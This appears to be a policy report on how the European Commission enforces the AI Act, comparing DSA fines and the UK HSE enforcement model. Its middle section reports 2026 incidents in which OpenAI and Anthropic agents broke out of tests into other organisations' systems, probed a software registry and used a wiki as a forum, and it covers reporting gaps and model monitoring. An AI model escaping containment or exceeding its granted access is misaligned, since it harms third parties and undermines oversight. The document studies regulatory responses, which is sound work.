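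If a provider pays its fine under the AI Act but continues the infringement, the Commission must prepare a second fining decision. The Digital Services Act allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which for a company with annual turnover of €10 billion could reach about €1.4 million for each day of delay. The AI Act has no such penalties, so a provider has less reason to comply quickly after its first case.

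Daily penalties do exist for the AI systems that the Office supervises. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the draft procedural rules for those systems, which the Commission published in October 2026. The draft is much like the rules for models, with access to the file through outside advisers and a five-year limit on fining that can restart, up to a maximum of ten years. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

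### What moves a fine up or down

Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and to take account of proportionality and the provider's commitments. It sets no formula for the fine. The X decision shows how the Commission applies a similar list of factors.

The Commission fined X €45 million for misleading users with its blue "verified" badge, €40 million for obstructing researchers and €35 million for an inadequate public record of its advertisements. It considered the badge the most serious breach because it harmed users directly. X's reach, with more than 100 million users a month in the EU for most of the period, made each breach more serious. The Commission also considered what X might have earned from the breaches, and how large a fine was needed to deter a group of that size. The one mitigating factor was that the law was new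 and this was the first decision under it. The Commission explained each factor but not how much each raised or lowered the fine, so another company can't use the decision to predict its own fine.

The €35 million is probably the nearest precedent for an AI provider whose training summary is missing or useless, because both duties exist to let outsiders examine what a company does. An AI provider could ask for the same first-case discount as X, but its claim would be weaker because it had a full year to prepare between the start of its duties and the first possible fine. However, it would seem to have a sound argument that this year should not count towards the duration of its breach, since nobody could have fined it then.

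A provider that signed the Code of Practice and carried out most of it has shown some effort, which should lower the fine. But signing also makes negligence easier to prove, which can raise the fine, because the company put in writing what it would do. If it promised an outside security test every six months and held none for two years, it can hardly claim that it didn't know what the law expected.

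Proportionality is a general principle of EU law. The courts ask whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would have worked as well, and whether the burden is excessive for the benefit. For a fine, this mostly means comparing the amount with the seriousness of the breach and the company's means. The courts also accept that deterring a bigger company may take a bigger fine, as the General Court held in the *Electrabel* merger case, which the Commission cited against X.

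The Commission's reasoning on proportionality was thin. It said each fine was a small share of X's turnover, and an even smaller share of that of all Musk's companies. But nearly any fine would pass that test, including a very high one for a trivial breach. A court should also ask whether the fine fits what the company did. By that standard, a start-up with €50 million in turnover should not pay anything close to €15 million for publishing a summary two months late.

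The Commission must also treat similar cases alike, so it needs a reason for fining one provider far more than another for the same breach. A provider can't avoid a fine altogether by showing that a rival went unpunished for the same breach, because EU courts don't accept that defence.

### How fast the Commission has been under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission's list of its DSA actions, updated on 6 November 2026, shows 16 sets of proceedings against 12 companies since December 2023, counting Facebook and Instagram together. Three had led to a fine. The Commission had also accepted binding commitments three times, and in November it accepted a fourth set, from Meta, on how users report illegal content (EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026)).

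| Case | Opened | Result | Months, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | Commitments, August 2024 | 3 |
| AliExpress, part of the case | March 2024 | Commitments, June 2025 | 15 |
| TikTok, advertising records | February 2024 | Commitments, December 2025 | 22 |
| Meta, reporting of illegal content | April 2024 | Commitments, November 2026 | 31 |
| Temu | October 2024 | Fine of €200 million, May 2026 | 19 |
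| X | December 2023 | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 | 24 |
| AliExpress, rest of the case | March 2024 | Fine of €550 million, July 2026 | 28 |

Commitments were not reliably quicker than fines. The one fast result came after the Commission told TikTok that it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later and promised that August to withdraw them permanently. A believable threat of immediate action seems to have achieved more than a long negotiation would have. However, one case can't prove much, and TikTok gave up only a minor feature.

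The Commission can accept a company's commitments on some issues and still fine it over others. It accepted commitments from AliExpress and, on the same day, issued preliminary findings on the rest of the case. It later fined the company for failing to police the sale of unsafe or illegal products, according to Chávarri (2026), in *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*.

In the three cases that ended in fines, the Commission opened proceedings between two and a little over four months after its first formal request for information. On that pattern, a case arising from the AI Office's letters of 24 August 2026 would open between the end of October and the end of December, so the Office was not yet slow by early December. If it opened a case at the end of the year and took as long as in the DSA cases, a fine would come between the summer of 2028 and the spring of 2029. By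 then the provider would probably have replaced the model in question several times.

Christoph argues that the early DSA cases made platforms take the law more seriously once they saw the Commission open proceedings, even before any fine. This may be true of some platforms, but not of X, which according to the Commission was still committing all three infringements two years after its case opened.

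### The case against X

The DSA's stricter duties began to apply to X on 28 August 2023. The Commission wrote informally eight days later to ask about a missing risk assessment, and sent its first formal request in October. It opened proceedings on 18 December. Over the next seven months it sent four more requests, held four meetings with the company, interviewed others and ran its own tests of the site. It adopted its preliminary findings on 12 July 2024.

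The evidence against X was fairly simple. Fabbri (2026) writes in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that X's tool for searching advertisements made every user wait three minutes and 20 seconds for a report, even an empty one. By May 2024, X had also rejected 95.8% of researchers' applications for data. Fabbri notes that outsiders could in principle have reproduced most of the findings without confidential documents.

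The case then slowed down. X replied in September 2024, and the Commission took another 14 months to decide. When X asked for feedback on its arguments in February 2025, the Commission answered that it was examining them carefully and remained available to talk. X changed its corporate structure that spring, which led to a sixth request for information in June. This explains only part of the delay.

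The Commission made X's companies and Musk personally liable for the €120 million fine. It gave X 60 working days to say how it would fix the badge, and 90 to fix it and submit a plan for the other two breaches, or face daily penalties. The Commission approved the plan in July 2026. The board of national regulators had called it insufficient, mainly because of weak audit arrangements, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission said it had clarified several points in response. X then had six months to carry out the plan, so researchers may wait until January 2027 for access that the law required in August 2023.

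The Commission was willing to fine an influential target, but it acted slowly and accepted a compromise. A stricter regulator would have sent the plan back until the audit was good enough. But another round of argument would have kept researchers waiting even longer, and an outside auditor will still check the result.

### Pressure from Washington and from industry

The X case is also the best-documented example of political pressure on the Commission. In January 2026 the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released the full decision before the Commission had published it. X asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to join the case on X's side (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A Commission spokesman replied that making laws to protect its citizens was the EU's "sovereign right" and that the Commission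 would defend its decision in court.

It is much harder to tell whether such pressure has changed any decision. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, an academic post published before the first fine, linked the slow pace to the complexity of the law and to tension with the United States over trade and the war in Ukraine. The 14-month wait in the X case fits that account, since it covered Donald Trump's return to office and the trade talks of 2025. But this was the first decision under a new law, and X was certain to challenge it, so it would have been slow anyway. In answer to a *Parliamentary question* (2025), Virkkunen said that the Commission was pursuing its open investigations "as a matter of priority".

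The pattern of fines is also some evidence that American pressure has affected enforcement. AliExpress and Temu, both Chinese in origin, account for €750 million of the €870 million in DSA fines. The Commission opened its case against Temu six months after its first cases against Meta, and it has fined Temu but not Meta. However, officials can show that a shop sells dangerous toys by buying some, whereas judging the design of a social network takes longer. The Commission's first DSA fine was also against an American company, and Soares reports that it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. On 3 December 2026 it issued new preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. American pressure has clearly not stopped enforcement, but the public record can't rule out that it delayed some decisions or reduced some fines.

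Industry has tried to influence enforcement mostly through consultations and lawsuits. Companies and trade associations commented on the draft procedure for AI models, in what looks like ordinary lobbying with a modest result. The final version gives providers an extra week to reply to preliminary findings, but it keeps the powers CCIA Europe disliked most, to reopen cases and to order interim measures.

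### Why AI cases may go differently

AI cases could be slower for several reasons. The DSA team began with a larger staff and experience of competition law, as Christoph notes, while the AI Office has few people able to test a model. Evidence will often be harder to obtain too. Finding out whether a developer ignored a warning from its own testers requires access to its internal records, whereas anyone could time X's search tool.

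The DSA's nearest equivalent to Article 55 is the duty of large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. The case against Meta over scam advertisements concerns that duty. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the proceedings began in April 2024, so the preliminary findings took 31 months. An AI case about inadequate safeguards could easily take as long.

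A case about a false answer or a refused test could be much quicker, because the Commission wouldn't have to prove that a model is dangerous. In 2017, only five months after sending formal objections, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information during the review of its WhatsApp takeover. The DSA caps fines for such breaches at 1% of turnover, but the AI Act allows the full 3%. The first fine under the AI Act may well be for how a provider dealt with the Office, and it could still be large.

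For serious breaches of the main duties, the AI Act's ceiling is half the DSA's 6%. The lower ceiling will rarely matter if the Commission stays as far below the maximum as it did when it fined X. The lack of daily penalties is a bigger weakness, because it affects providers that have already decided to resist.

In some cases the Commission will be able to choose between the AI Act and the DSA. It opened a DSA investigation into X's chatbot Grok in January 2026, before its AI Act powers began. On 31 August it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and the stricter DSA duties apply four months after the company receives the decision. The Commission could then use the DSA if ChatGPT harms its users in Europe, and that law has a higher ceiling on fines and allows daily penalties. The DSA would be much less useful against a weakness in the underlying model that OpenAI sells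 to other businesses, because those businesses build their own products on it.

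## How the Commission handled the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026

The AI Office's first serious case began in July 2026, before the Office had any power to deal with it. That month OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) got into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had signed the whole Code of Practice and were in contact with the Office, so their cases are the best evidence so far of how the Commission treats a fairly cooperative provider after something has gone badly wrong.

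### What the companies told the Commission

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026; date from Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents behind the attack ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model it had not released. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July.

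The next day, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally" (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

For OpenAI, "before" presumably means before the company's own role became public, since the attack itself was public from 16 July. The Commission may well have learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement and of its cause from OpenAI. OpenAI did report the breach to the Office under the Act, according to Henning in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The officials did not say whether Anthropic had filed a formal report or only briefed them.

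OpenAI was less forthcoming about other incidents. In findings published on 11 September, independent security researchers said its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Henning that the Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report.

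In another case, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Henning wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported this incident either, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported it. Both accounts can be right if OpenAI filed its report late.

### What counts as a serious incident

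Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports.

It defines a serious incident by its outcome. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

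- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Commission's draft guidance on these outcomes, which Taylor Wessing (2025) summarised, concerns the separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. A list like this works well for a faulty medical device, but less well for a model that breaks into a company's network and leaves after doing little damage. A supervisor would want to hear about that incident the same day, even though it may fit none of the four outcomes.

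The Code of Practice is more specific about timing. Signatories promise a first report within a set number of days of learning that their model was involved: two for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the other kinds of serious harm. If OpenAI learned of its model's involvement only after Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July, any report it filed before its own disclosure on 21 July would have met the five-day deadline.

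The RubyGems incident is harder to classify. By OpenAI's account, there was nothing to report. Even by the researchers' account, a failed attempt to exploit a flaw may not count as a breach. The same gap affects the German website incident. The Next Web points out that nobody has shown measurable harm there and that no deadline clearly applies. Henning suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly. If so, the law's wording partly supports that reading. This is a fault in the rule, because a supervisor can learn nearly as much about a model from an attack that fails by luck as from one that succeeds.

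The Commission has tried to encourage incident reporting. According to act legal, its reporting template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In early September, the Commission also urged developers to take reporting seriously. It could do more by stating in guidance that escapes from a test environment and failed attacks count as reportable incidents.

### From talks to formal requests

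For the first three weeks after its powers began on 2 August, the Office relied on information the companies chose to give it. On 24 August it sent its first general round of information requests, asking, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The Commission's public tone hardened on 11 September, when a spokesman warned, in the statement Cornelißen reported, that it could have models recalled in extreme cases. A few days later OpenAI disclosed more cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions, and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The Commission told Henning that it was assessing recent safety improvements at the AI companies and discussing planned changes to how they align and control their models.

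On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting. According to the European Commission, it covered models escaping control, how well developers can monitor their models, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, the experts saw leading companies investing in ever more powerful models while their security and safety practices remained inadequate, and feared that many incidents might go unreported. They also said that more capable models tend to drift further from what their designers intended.

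A few days after the meeting, a news agency interview with Executive Vice-President Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of formal requests, apparently for the first time. Virkkunen suggested that some of the industry's talk of human extinction might be marketing, but said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to inside-it.ch's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then linked the requests to the summer's break-ins. The Office had found the documents the companies provided voluntarily insufficient, so it sent requests they were legally required to answer.

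It is unclear when the Office sent these requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates them to October. But the topics Virkkunen listed that month were the same as those in the August letters, and inside-it.ch presents OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the companies that the Commission had earlier declined to name. Most likely, both companies received the general safety questions in August and more specific questions about the incidents later.

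In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, citing the news service Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The first of these questions is surprisingly basic, because providers already have to track and document serious incidents. A company that follows the rules should be able to send a list within days. The Commission may have been asking about a wider class of incidents than the companies had recorded, or checking their earlier answers. If neither company could produce a complete list four months after the break-ins, that would itself be evidence that they had broken the rules.

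### Where the matter stood in early December

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened proceedings against either company. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both and could open them that month, though the decision might slip to January, according to Stanciuc. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies.

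The Commission has therefore received answers but has announced no view on them. It has not publicly accused either company of breaking the Act.

### Whether the Act covers tests before release

Both companies have a serious legal defence in Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion is sensible because developers need to find out whether a model can do dangerous things before they sell it, and they might test less if every bad result led a regulator to intervene.

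Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks lawmakers never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped. Küsters makes a similar argument in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of an unreleased model, but Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market. Courts are also reluctant to interpret a law broadly when the result is a fine.

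An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that if a model escapes and has an impact on the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for adopting such a rule, but only weak support for reading the present rule that way. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to someone, and these agents were not supplied to Hugging Face, which had not asked for them. The exemption in Article 2(8) has no exception for harm outside the laboratory. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the break-ins were not such testing, because the Act defines it as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose and nobody planned them.

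The Commission has a better argument in the Hugging Face case. Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was a released product available in Europe. If it was already on sale at the time of the incident, OpenAI was not testing it "before" release and had to assess and reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI can answer, as it has said publicly, that the unreleased model was mainly responsible. But the definition of a serious incident includes indirect causes, so GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part might be enough to require a report.

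Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, a member of the Scientific Panel, also conclude in Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable. They warn that future incidents may not be reportable. An escape involving only unreleased models would be the obvious example.

The Act may cover even the unreleased model. If OpenAI built it from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale, the Commission could treat the two as one model that was already on the market. The Office can ask for the training history, which would show whether the models share a pre-training run but not whether the law treats them as one. The Office should also ask Anthropic which of its models were involved and whether each was on sale in the EU on the day of the test.

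The Commission's guidelines also treat a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. An internal security test is hardly essential to a product. The second condition might be met if an escaped agent reached Europeans' personal data, which is one reason the Commission needs to know where the EU was affected. But a judge might read "internal processes" as covering only routine use, not an accident.

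The Code goes further in covering work done before a model's release. Signatories agree to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Their security measures must guard against insider threats, which under the Code include sabotage by models and their attempts to copy themselves out. Having signed the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that containment during testing is outside the Office's remit. They could still argue this in court, because a voluntary code can't extend a law, and breaking a commitment in the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act.

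The companies could also defend themselves on timing. Both disclosed their incidents before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the law provided at the time of the offence. The duties were already binding on newer models, but a fine for the break-ins alone would be risky. The Commission would do better to rely on failures that continued after 2 August, such as still leaving escapes out of the risk assessment for a model on sale. Bloomberg's sources seem to have something similar in mind, since according to Stanciuc they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

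On balance, the Commission has a fair case on GPT-5.6 Sol and a poor one on any model that was entirely new and unreleased. It should argue the narrow case first. If it relies entirely on the virus comparison and loses, developers will have a judgment that escapes during testing are outside the Act.

### How fast the Commission moved

If the August letters covered the incidents, the Commission made its first formal demand 34 days after OpenAI's disclosure and 22 days after it gained the power to make one, which is quick for a new regulator. If it asked about the incidents only in October, it took more than two months and acted at about the same time as the United States. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition authority, sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises.

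Opening proceedings in December would be no slower than in the early cases under the Digital Services Act. But a social network's advertising database changes slowly, while AI developers keep running new tests with stronger models. Virkkunen has herself warned that incidents like the Hugging Face attack are likely to recur, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. To be useful, enforcement therefore has to come before the next escape, and no one knows when that will be. By that standard, four months without any public requirement to improve containment is slow, even if both companies have improved it voluntarily.

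### Whether it should have gone further

As of early December, the Commission was known to have used only information requests against the two companies. The groups behind November's open letter want it to use its stronger powers too. They argue that the latest models have gained dangerous cyberattack abilities, and that escaped AI systems have already attacked European IT systems.

The Commission had good reasons to collect facts first. Its legal theory requires an impact on the EU market, so asking where the EU was affected is part of building the case. Euronews reported that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU, but a news report won't be enough evidence for a court. The two companies also told the Commission about the incidents before their involvement was public. If the Commission had penalized them immediately, the next company might have consulted its lawyers before notifying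 the AI Office.

Removing a model from the market would also have been poorly suited to the problem. The break-ins happened during the companies' own tests, and a European sales ban on GPT-5.6 Sol would not stop OpenAI from testing it in California. The Office needs the companies to contain their models better, detect break-ins sooner and report them more fully, and a binding commitment is a more direct way to achieve this.

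The groups are more persuasive about evaluations. The Office could have started one in August, while the companies were still writing their replies. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol could have shown how readily it tries to leave a closed environment, which no policy document can establish. The Commission also reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). After an accident, the engineers who were on duty are usually better witnesses than the legal department. If the Office has neither started an evaluation nor interviewed staff, patience doesn't explain why, because both would help it gather facts.

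How the Office treats unreported incidents matters even more. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach and received formal questions about it. It did not report the RubyGems incident, and as of mid-September the only known consequence was that the Office was "in contact" with it. If this pattern continued, companies would learn that they face less scrutiny when they don't report. The November question about the number of incidents partly corrects this, because a provider can now be fined for leaving one out of its answer. The Office should also make clear that it will treat an incident discovered by outsiders more severely than a similar one that the provider reported promptly.

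### How open it was

Commission spokespeople told journalists which incidents OpenAI had formally reported and which it had not. Regulators often refuse to discuss individual companies. The publicity gives OpenAI a reason to report more. The Commission also announced the subjects of the Scientific Panel's special meeting and, by November, the main subjects of its questions.

The Commission was much less open about its own decisions. Virkkunen took about seven weeks from the first requests to confirm that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The Commission's position on the research exemption affects every developer of an advanced model, but it came from an anonymous official speaking to one news outlet. Companies deciding whether to report an escape during testing need that position in writing, with reasons. Publishing it would reveal nothing about the two investigations, although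 it would give the companies' lawyers an earlier look at the Commission's argument.

Most of what the public knows about the incidents still comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. These investigators look for causes and leave blame to others, so they can publish a detailed account without waiting for a court. The AI Office both collects the facts and may later use them to support a fine, which gives the Office and the companies a reason to say little until the case is over.

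## How the Health and Safety Executive decides what enforcement to take

The AI Act lists what the Commission can do to a provider, but it doesn't specify how serious a failing must be before officials move from asking questions to giving orders. HSE has published how it decides this for British workplaces. Its *Enforcement Policy Statement* (2015) sets out the principles, and its *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* turns them into steps that lead from an inspector's findings to a recommended action.

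HSE still requires all staff who make enforcement decisions, both its own and local authorities', to follow the policy, according to its web page *Enforcement Policy Statement (EPS)*, updated in January 2026. The Model is only a guide. Under HSE's internal guidance, *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*, a decision is good if it fits the policy, whether or not it fits the Model.

### The legal duty and proportionality

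The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and other people whom their work could harm, "so far as is reasonably practicable". This means an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died in a collapse underground.

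Suppose a machine guard costs £5,000 and would prevent injuries with an expected cost of £4,000. The British test requires the employer to fit it, because £5,000 is not grossly more than £4,000, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. If the guard cost £400,000, the employer could probably refuse. No statute fixes the ratio. In court, the employer has to prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more. The employer must also work out which precautions it needs, so HSE doesn't have to write a rule for every machine.

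HSE calls anyone with a duty under health and safety law a duty holder. Its policy has five principles for dealing with duty holders: proportionality, targeting, consistency, transparency and accountability. The most important is proportionality, which requires inspectors to match their action to the risk and to how far the duty holder has fallen short of the law. Inspectors must also consider the economic effect of their action, but under the policy some risks, particularly in major-hazard industries, are too serious to permit whatever the economic cost.

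Targeting means HSE concentrates on the most serious risks and on the people best placed to control them. Low-risk businesses can generally expect no enforcement unless someone has been harmed. Consistency means taking a similar approach in similar circumstances, though inspectors still have a good deal of discretion.

### What an inspector can do

An HSE inspector can enter a workplace at any reasonable time without a warrant, and at any hour if the situation may be dangerous. The inspector can take photographs and samples, copy documents, order the company to leave a machine untouched, and require people to answer questions. Prosecutors can't use those answers against the person who gave them.

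The mildest responses to a breach are a verbal warning and a letter. A letter can be expensive, because a company in material breach of the law pays for the inspector's time under a scheme called fee for intervention. HSE (2026) raised its hourly rates in April 2026 on the principle that those who create risks should pay for regulating them. In a 2014 review of HSE for the government, Martin Temple criticised the scheme for linking HSE's income to finding fault.

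An improvement notice requires the duty holder to fix a breach of the law by a set date at least 21 days away. A prohibition notice stops an activity that carries a risk of serious personal injury. It can take effect at once, and the inspector doesn't have to find a breach. The duty holder can appeal against either notice to an employment tribunal. An appeal suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal decides otherwise.

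Ignoring either kind of notice is a crime. In December 2020 an explosion killed four people at Wessex Water's sewage works in Avonmouth. Seven weeks later an inspector served a notice giving the company seven weeks to show that it had properly assessed the site's fire and explosion risks. According to HSE's *Fine for animal bedding manufacturer after worker loses fingers in machinery* (2026), a page that collects several press releases, Wessex Water pleaded guilty in November 2026 to failing to comply with that notice and to the safety failings behind the explosion.

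Prosecution holds a duty holder to account for what it has already done, and HSE can combine it with a notice. In England and Wales HSE decides whether to prosecute, while in Scotland the public prosecutor does. There must be a realistic prospect of conviction, and the case must be in the public interest. Under the policy, HSE should normally prosecute, or recommend it in Scotland, if a duty holder:

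- caused a death by breaking the law;
- committed an offence grave enough to warrant it, given the actual or potential harm or the offender's record;
- recklessly disregarded safety requirements;
- repeatedly broke the law in ways that created significant risk, or persistently complied poorly;
- worked without a required licence or safety case, or seriously departed from one;
- managed safety far below the legal standard and so created significant risk;
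- ignored a notice, or repeated a breach after a formal caution;
- wilfully gave false information, or tried to deceive, about a matter that creates significant risk;
- intentionally obstructed inspectors.

HSE can also prosecute directors and managers if the company's offence happened with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. The courts set the penalty. A company faces an unlimited fine, and an individual can go to prison for up to two years.

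### Dealing with immediate danger

To see how the Model works, suppose an inspector visits a small engineering workshop and finds a lathe turning a long steel bar. One end of the bar sticks out behind the machine and spins without a guard, and workers walk past it to reach the storeroom. HSE uses an unguarded bar as one of its own examples, but the other details here are imaginary.

The inspector first decides which problems belong together. Poor driver training, bad lighting and missing walkways, for instance, may all contribute to the same risk from vehicles. HSE calls such a problem, or group of problems, a "priority for action". In the workshop, the priority for action is just the bar.

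The inspector deals first with any risk of serious personal injury, by prohibiting the activity, seizing the dangerous object and making it safe, or both. Here a prohibition notice stops use of the lathe until the company fits a guard. This removes nearly all the immediate risk, but the inspector still works through the remaining steps, because the notice doesn't ensure that the company will keep its machines safe in future or settle whether it deserves punishment.

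### Measuring the risk gap

The risk gap is the difference between the risk the inspector finds and the risk that would remain if the duty holder obeyed the law. The second of these is the benchmark. Inspectors rate both by consequence and likelihood, normally in words instead of numbers. The consequence is:

- **serious** if the event could credibly cause death, a permanently disabling injury, an injury that needs immediate hospital treatment, or a permanent, progressive or irreversible illness;
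- **significant** if it could credibly keep someone from normal work for more than three days, or cause a reversible illness or temporary disability;
- **minor** if it is anything less.

HSE rates likelihood as probable, possible, remote or nil/negligible. This is the likelihood of the uncontrolled event, such as a crane dropping its load, not how often the crane lifts something. HSE has one chart for risks to a single person or a few people and another for multiple casualties. It mostly reserves the second for major hazards that could reach beyond the site, or for threats to many members of the public, such as Legionella bacteria from a cooling tower.

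The spinning bar creates a probable risk of serious injury. Regulation 11 of the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 requires effective measures to keep people away from it. A proper guard would leave the bar just as dangerous but stop anyone from touching it, so the benchmark is no likelihood of serious injury. On HSE's chart for low casualties, the gap between the actual risk and this benchmark is "extreme", the largest of four sizes, followed by substantial, moderate and nominal.

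Some precautions reduce the consequence of an accident rather than its likelihood. If builders can't put a barrier along the edge of a floor, they may have to install nets. A worker is then just as likely to fall, but a possible serious injury becomes a possible minor one.

Inspectors rate the harm that could happen, regardless of whether any has happened yet. A workshop where a hazard has hurt nobody therefore has the same risk gap as one where the same hazard has killed someone. This is one of the Model's best features, because a regulator that rated only actual harm could not act until someone had been hurt.

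The ratings depend on judgement. HSE accepts that likelihood can be subjective and that it varies within and between industries. HSE's *Appendix* for staff who write enforcement guidance says that inspectors need help even where data are poor or non-existent, and asks the writers to explain how they estimated the risk. Two competent inspectors could still disagree about whether an accident is probable or only possible, which can change the size of the gap.

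### How authoritative the broken standard is

The inspector next asks where the duty holder could have found out what to do. HSE divides standards into three kinds:

- **Defined** standards are minimum requirements in Acts, regulations, orders or Approved Codes of Practice, which have special legal status.
- **Established** standards include other codes and technical standards linked to legislation, and published or commonly known levels of performance.
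- **Interpretative** standards are ones that HSE or its specialists put forward without publishing them generally, or that an inspector works out from first principles.

Combining the standard with the risk gap gives what HSE calls the initial enforcement expectation. A separate scale covers administrative duties that don't directly control a risk, such as reporting accidents. These are the results:

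| What the inspector finds | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk gap | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice |
| Substantial risk gap | Improvement notice | Improvement notice | Letter |
| Moderate risk gap | Improvement notice | Letter | Letter |
| Nominal risk gap | Verbal warning | Verbal warning | Verbal warning |
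| Administrative duty: absent | Improvement notice | Improvement notice | Letter |
| Administrative duty: inadequate | Improvement notice | Letter | Verbal warning |
| Administrative duty: minor fault | Verbal warning | Verbal warning | Verbal warning |

A company has less excuse for breaking a rule it could have looked up, so enforcement is weaker when the standard is unclear. If the gap is extreme, the company still receives an improvement notice, but the table no longer indicates prosecution. If the gap is substantial and there is no published guidance, the company receives a letter instead of a notice.

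The rule about the bar is a defined standard, so the table indicates an improvement notice and possible prosecution. The lathe is already out of use, but an improvement notice could require the company to set up regular checks of the guards on all its machines. According to HSE's *Enforcement decision*, finding no gap would have suggested that the company was meeting or exceeding the legal standard.

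### The duty holder's record and conduct

The inspector forms the initial expectation without considering who the duty holder is. The inspector then considers whether there have been similar incidents, whether anyone has taken enforcement action over similar issues, whether the company broke the law on purpose to save money, and whether the breach caused serious harm, along with the company's inspection history and the general state of the workplace. After considering these factors, the inspector usually keeps the initial expectation or moves it by one level. For example, if the inspection history and general conditions are good, the inspector may send a letter instead of an improvement notice, while a bad record can lead to a prosecution as well as the notice.

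The inspector can also consider whether management is able and willing to comply, but this question appears only in HSE's flowcharts for letters and verbal warnings. The flowcharts for improvement and prohibition notices use the company's record and conduct instead. A cooperative attitude can therefore spare a company a harsher response to a fairly small problem, but it has much less effect when the problem is large. HSE also says that a duty holder's previous record doesn't affect the case for prosecution when the risk is high and the duty holder has fallen extremely far short of a clear and well-known standard.

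Suppose HSE wrote to the workshop two years ago about an unguarded drill. The inspector would count the letter as earlier enforcement on a similar issue, which would strengthen the case for prosecution. The letter also suggests that the company fixes individual machines without checking for the same fault elsewhere.

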